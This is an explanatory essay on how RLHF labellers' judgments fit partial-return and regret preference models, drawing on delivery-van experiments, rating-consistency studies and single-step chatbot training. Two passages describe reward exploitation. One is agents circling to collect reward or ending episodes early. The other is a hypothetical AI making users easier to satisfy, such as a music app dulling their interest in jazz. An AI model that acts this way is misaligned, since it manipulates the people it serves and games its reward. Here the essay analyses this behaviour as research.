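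Developers typically train chatbots as if each reply were a single-step decision, ignoring later turns in the conversation. This assumption needs a justification if the learned score is a reward. Reading the score as an advantage also removes this assumption, because an advantage already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

In practice the algorithm only approximates the advantage, and the arbitrary constant causes trouble again. If the best actions come out slightly above 0, the agent can collect reward forever by going in circles. If they come out slightly below 0, it may hurry to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds, comparing agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action it rated highest. The two differed in 75 runs. The researchers could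 predict which would do better in 73 of these by checking whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total reward and whether the best behaviour ended the episode.

One partial remedy is to let segments continue after the episode ends, with steps where nothing happens and the reward is 0. In the simulations, this moved the values of the best actions closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that partial return is safe to use, because an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode still often appears.

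Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that this account may explain the mismatched result, but leave the question to future work. It does not fit all their data, because the control group's choices also fit regret much better than partial return, yet the partial return model often failed to learn from them. The account could explain why asking about "immediate outcomes" helped partial return learning when the full lesson did not, although both studies used the same pool of 500 pairs. People who answered that question still gave some weight to where the van ended up, and this imperfect conformance may have supplied the information that strict partial return leaves out.

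## Expression and values: can answers change while wants stay the same?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present their interventions as a change in how people use their reward function to make choices, with the reward function itself left alone. The claim rests on four premises, which the paper never sets out as a list:

1. People have a reward function.
2. They turn it into choices by a rule, and the rule can vary.
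3. An intervention can change the rule without changing the reward function.
4. Choices that follow the rule an algorithm assumes reveal the reward function better than other choices do.

The experiments provide good evidence that researchers can change people's choices, and mixed evidence that doing so is worthwhile. They provide much less evidence about whether people have a reward function and whether the training leaves it unchanged.

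### Is there a reward function to leave alone?

In every study, the researchers supplied the reward function. They described the van's score as money, and in the quiz afterwards, the full mark for "What is the goal of this world?" went to people who answered that it was to maximise profit. They had little alternative, because checking a choice against a preference model requires knowing the rewards behind it. But this meant participants were supposed to set aside their own preferences, such as a willingness to drive further to avoid a sheep, and consider only the price. The studies therefore test whether people can apply different rules to prices they have just learned. They can't show what happens to people's existing values, because nobody measured them.

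With chatbots, labellers may have no such definite preference to leave unchanged. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to argue that many RLHF labels do not reflect real preferences. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, giving what survey researchers call non-attitudes. In other cases, they form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If a labeller does that, there is no earlier preference to preserve, and asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" helps create one.

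Their own evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 cases in which the exchange was exactly the same and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, 4 as errors such as careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. (They had picked these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions do not apply to labels in general.)

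The figures from PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, are weaker than they look. The overall inconsistency rate was 36%, but in four of the seven pairs one request was more harmful than the other, so their scores should differ. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 17% of ratings were more than 30 points apart, which is still a lot. Less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the totals towards permissiveness. Part of this gap may be arithmetic, because someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

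None of these ratings is a choice between two segments. Someone whose scores vary by 20 points could still choose the same reply from a pair every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues partly concede the objection. They compare people's labels to survey answers and doubt that the labels simply record fixed preferences, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to leave an underlying reward function unchanged. They cite *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026); Booth also worked on the influence paper. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* describes RLHF as part survey research and part content moderation, with developers telling raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filtering out or merging disagreements. If that is right, training has no uninfluenced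 answers to spoil, because raters already label under instructions, and the remaining question is whether those instructions match the preference model the algorithm assumes.

The argument could also work without assuming that people have a full reward function. They would only have to weigh what is in front of them in roughly the same way from one question to the next, and most people probably do when comparing a car crash with a late arrival. But one person in PRISM rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, which makes even this weaker assumption look doubtful in that case.

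### What else changes an answer

In the delivery studies, displays and lessons changed people's choices, which supports the idea that people can follow different rules. But a choice depends on more than rewards and a rule for comparing them.

Dandekar and colleagues tested how people's beliefs about the agent's abilities affect their answers. They showed some of their 259 participants a video of a simulated car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and the rest no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car did it imperfectly, and the other showed slower driving with more room for error.

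Of the 138 people left after attention checks and balancing, those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash will be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis kept only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so it is unclear how far the result extends to less confident ones.

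A short video presumably did not change anyone's opinion of car crashes, so the same wants produced different answers. This supports the distinction between wants and answers that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rely on, but also means that people are harder to train to answer as a preference model assumes. The regret model assumes that the agent will act as well as possible after the segment ends, so a labeller who expects the car to make mistakes will depart from the model even if their wants are the same and they understand the rule.

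Knowing what their answers are for can also change how people answer. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Some participants knew that their decisions would train an AI to play. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair splits more often, even though this lost them money.

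*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), by the same researchers, contrasts two possible reasons for the shift, an intuitive response driven by social norms and a deliberate attempt at personal gain, and uses three more experiments to study how much people deliberate. Under either explanation, an algorithm that treats these answers as reports of how people would play for money will misinterpret them. Similarly, a labeller watching a delivery van might pick the path they would like it to learn, whatever question they were asked.

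In the 2024 experiments, people also kept up the new behaviour after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained anything. This may have been habit rather than a change in what they valued, but it did spread beyond the task that prompted it, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to change expression alone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not report testing whether their lessons had similar after-effects.

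### Expressing a value or following an instruction

People trained in partial return had to say which path had the highest score so far. Somebody who wanted the delivery company to go bankrupt could answer that correctly, so the answers may not have expressed anything people wanted.

After participants had judged the paths, the researchers reminded them of the rule they had learned, that the better path always has the higher score of the relevant kind, and asked how often they agreed with it, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. In the spaceship study, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6 (p < 0.05). Each group had only ten people, but the gap appeared in both studies. Participants may have agreed out of politeness, since the researchers asking the question had just taught them the rule, but both groups had the same reason to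 be polite.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues read the gap as a sign that people's own views are closer to regret. It is also evidence of obedience, because the partial return group followed its rule in about three quarters of its choices even though its average agreement with the rule was only just above the middle of the scale. Some people probably picked paths they did not think were better. This partly supports the claim that wants stay the same, since people who had adopted the rule as their own would presumably have agreed with it more. But a label the labeller disagrees with does not express a preference in any ordinary sense. The regret group had less of this problem, though its lesson also changed people's choices less.

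Still, a rule of this kind tells people how to add things up and can leave them to decide what counts. If we ask someone to compare two driving clips only by what happens in them, they still decide how much worse a near miss is than a minute's delay, so their answer can both follow the instruction and express a value. The delivery studies could not show this, because the researchers fixed the weight of each outcome as well as the rule. In the spaceship study, they fixed a new set of weights.

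How much it matters that labellers follow a rule they were taught depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Labellers may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can freely overrule them. They may provide evidence about facts or what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves, as a representative sample of the public. Teaching a rule seems harmless when labellers stand in for the designers, and resembles calibrating an instrument when they provide evidence. It is harder to defend when they are supposed to have authority, because a designer who tells the public's representatives to ignore everything after the end of the clip has already made part of their decision.

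Another possibility is that the lessons merely taught people the prices better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that this would have improved the fit to both models. That works for the partial return lesson but less clearly for the regret lesson. People who took the regret lesson fit the regret model better than the control group did, and apparently fit the partial return model at least as well as the control group. Better knowledge of the prices would produce much the same pattern. The researchers accept that some such learning may be mixed in with the effect they were looking for, but expect it to be minor. Even where their reply works, it concerns what people knew and can't establish that they went on wanting the same things.

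This kind of influence differs from an AI steering what people want. An AI rewarded for satisfying people can gain by making them easier to satisfy. For example, a music app that is only good at finding pop songs would gain if its users lost interest in jazz. In the delivery studies, people designed the lessons before any reward learning began, and the algorithm could not change them. A company could still choose the lesson that suits its product, and outsiders would probably struggle to notice. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents on alignment since 2017 and concluded that developers disclose too little about RLHF for others to evaluate deployed systems properly.

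### A lottery ticket judged in two ways

Whether labels that follow the assumed rule reveal more depends on the rule and what one hopes to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery ticket. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $1,000. The expected payout is $1, so a buyer loses $1 on average.

Someone who judges outcomes will prefer a clip of a winner, who is up $998, to a clip of a person who never played, and will rank a clip of a loser, who is down $2, last. Someone who judges decisions will prefer the person who never played, and will be indifferent between the winner and the loser because both made the same mistake. The outcome labels show that winning is better than losing but, as with the earlier gamble, not whether the ticket is worth buying. The decision labels show that it isn't worth buying, but not that anyone would like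 to win.

The missing information matters when circumstances change. If the same ticket won one time in a hundred, buying it would gain $8 on average. An algorithm could calculate this from the new odds if it had the values of winning and losing, but not if it had only the old decision labels. Knox and colleagues mention this kind of generalisation as a reason to learn a reward function.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest collecting both kinds of label in separate datasets and learning from them together. They have not yet tried this. The algorithm would need to know which rule produced each label, so labellers would have to follow one rule without mixing in the other. The wording study gives some reason to doubt that they could, because people asked about immediate outcomes still paid some attention to where the van ended up.

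Labels that follow regret perfectly can also mislead if the agent sometimes moves at random. Dandekar and colleagues simulated such an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff cells that each subtracted 200. A simulated labeller judged the agent's paths using an assumption about how often it moved at random. When the true rate was 50%, a labeller who assumed no random moves taught the agent to walk close to the cliffs, and it scored −8.5 on average, against −7.4 with a labeller who assumed the right rate. When the true rate was 10%, however, the agent scored higher with the labeller who assumed no random moves (3.1) than with the one who assumed the right rate (1.5). Teaching people to imagine the "biggest possible final score" could therefore backfire with an unreliable agent, though this simulation is weak evidence of how often it would.

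### When a whole reply counts as one step

In the usual training of a language model, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and each reply is a segment with a single step. (The model writes the reply piece by piece, but the user can only react once it is finished.) The sums in the preference models then shrink to one term each:

P(reply 1 ≻ reply 2) = logistic(g(reply 1) − g(reply 2))

The algorithm fits a score g, which is a reward under the partial return model and the optimal advantage under the regret model. The labels, the loss and the fitted numbers are the same in both cases.

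The justification for how developers then use g is different. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In a segment with one step, t is 0, so the multiplier is 1 whatever the value of γ. The labels therefore contain no information about γ, and developers have to choose it themselves. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the methods behind ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Llama 2 in effect set it to 0. The model learns to give the reply with the highest g, without counting rewards from later turns.

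If we read g as an advantage, we don't need to justify that choice, because picking the highest g is then correct for whatever γ the labellers had in mind. The two readings agree when the interaction ends with the reply, as in summarising a document, because there is no future to consider.

In a longer conversation, the algorithm is the same under either preference model, but people's judgments may differ. Suppose a user makes a vague request. A guess is worth 3 points now and leaves the conversation in a state worth 4, for a total of 7. A clarifying question is worth nothing now but leads to an answer worth 10. Someone who judges the reply by what it delivers immediately will pick the guess, while someone who judges how good the decision was will pick the question. A developer who trains with γ at 0 on labels from people who pick the guess will get a chatbot that guesses. Single-step training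 therefore effectively removes the differences between preference models in the algorithm, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write, but not necessarily in the labels. Regret would be the natural target for ordinary chatbot labelling, at least where conversations continue.

Getting labellers to follow regret would be hard because they would have to imagine how the rest of the conversation might go. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that even partial return is hard to grasp when applied to language model outputs. Changing the wording of the question would be easier, but in the delivery world, the question about decision-making had no clear effect on people's choices.

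Their approach would be better suited to comparing whole stretches of a conversation, but as far as they knew, developers had not yet widely used such interactions in training as of April 2026. Labellers' beliefs about the agent would probably matter more there too, because a long task leaves more time for things to go wrong after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. This would correct labellers' beliefs about the agent without giving them a rule for comparing clips.
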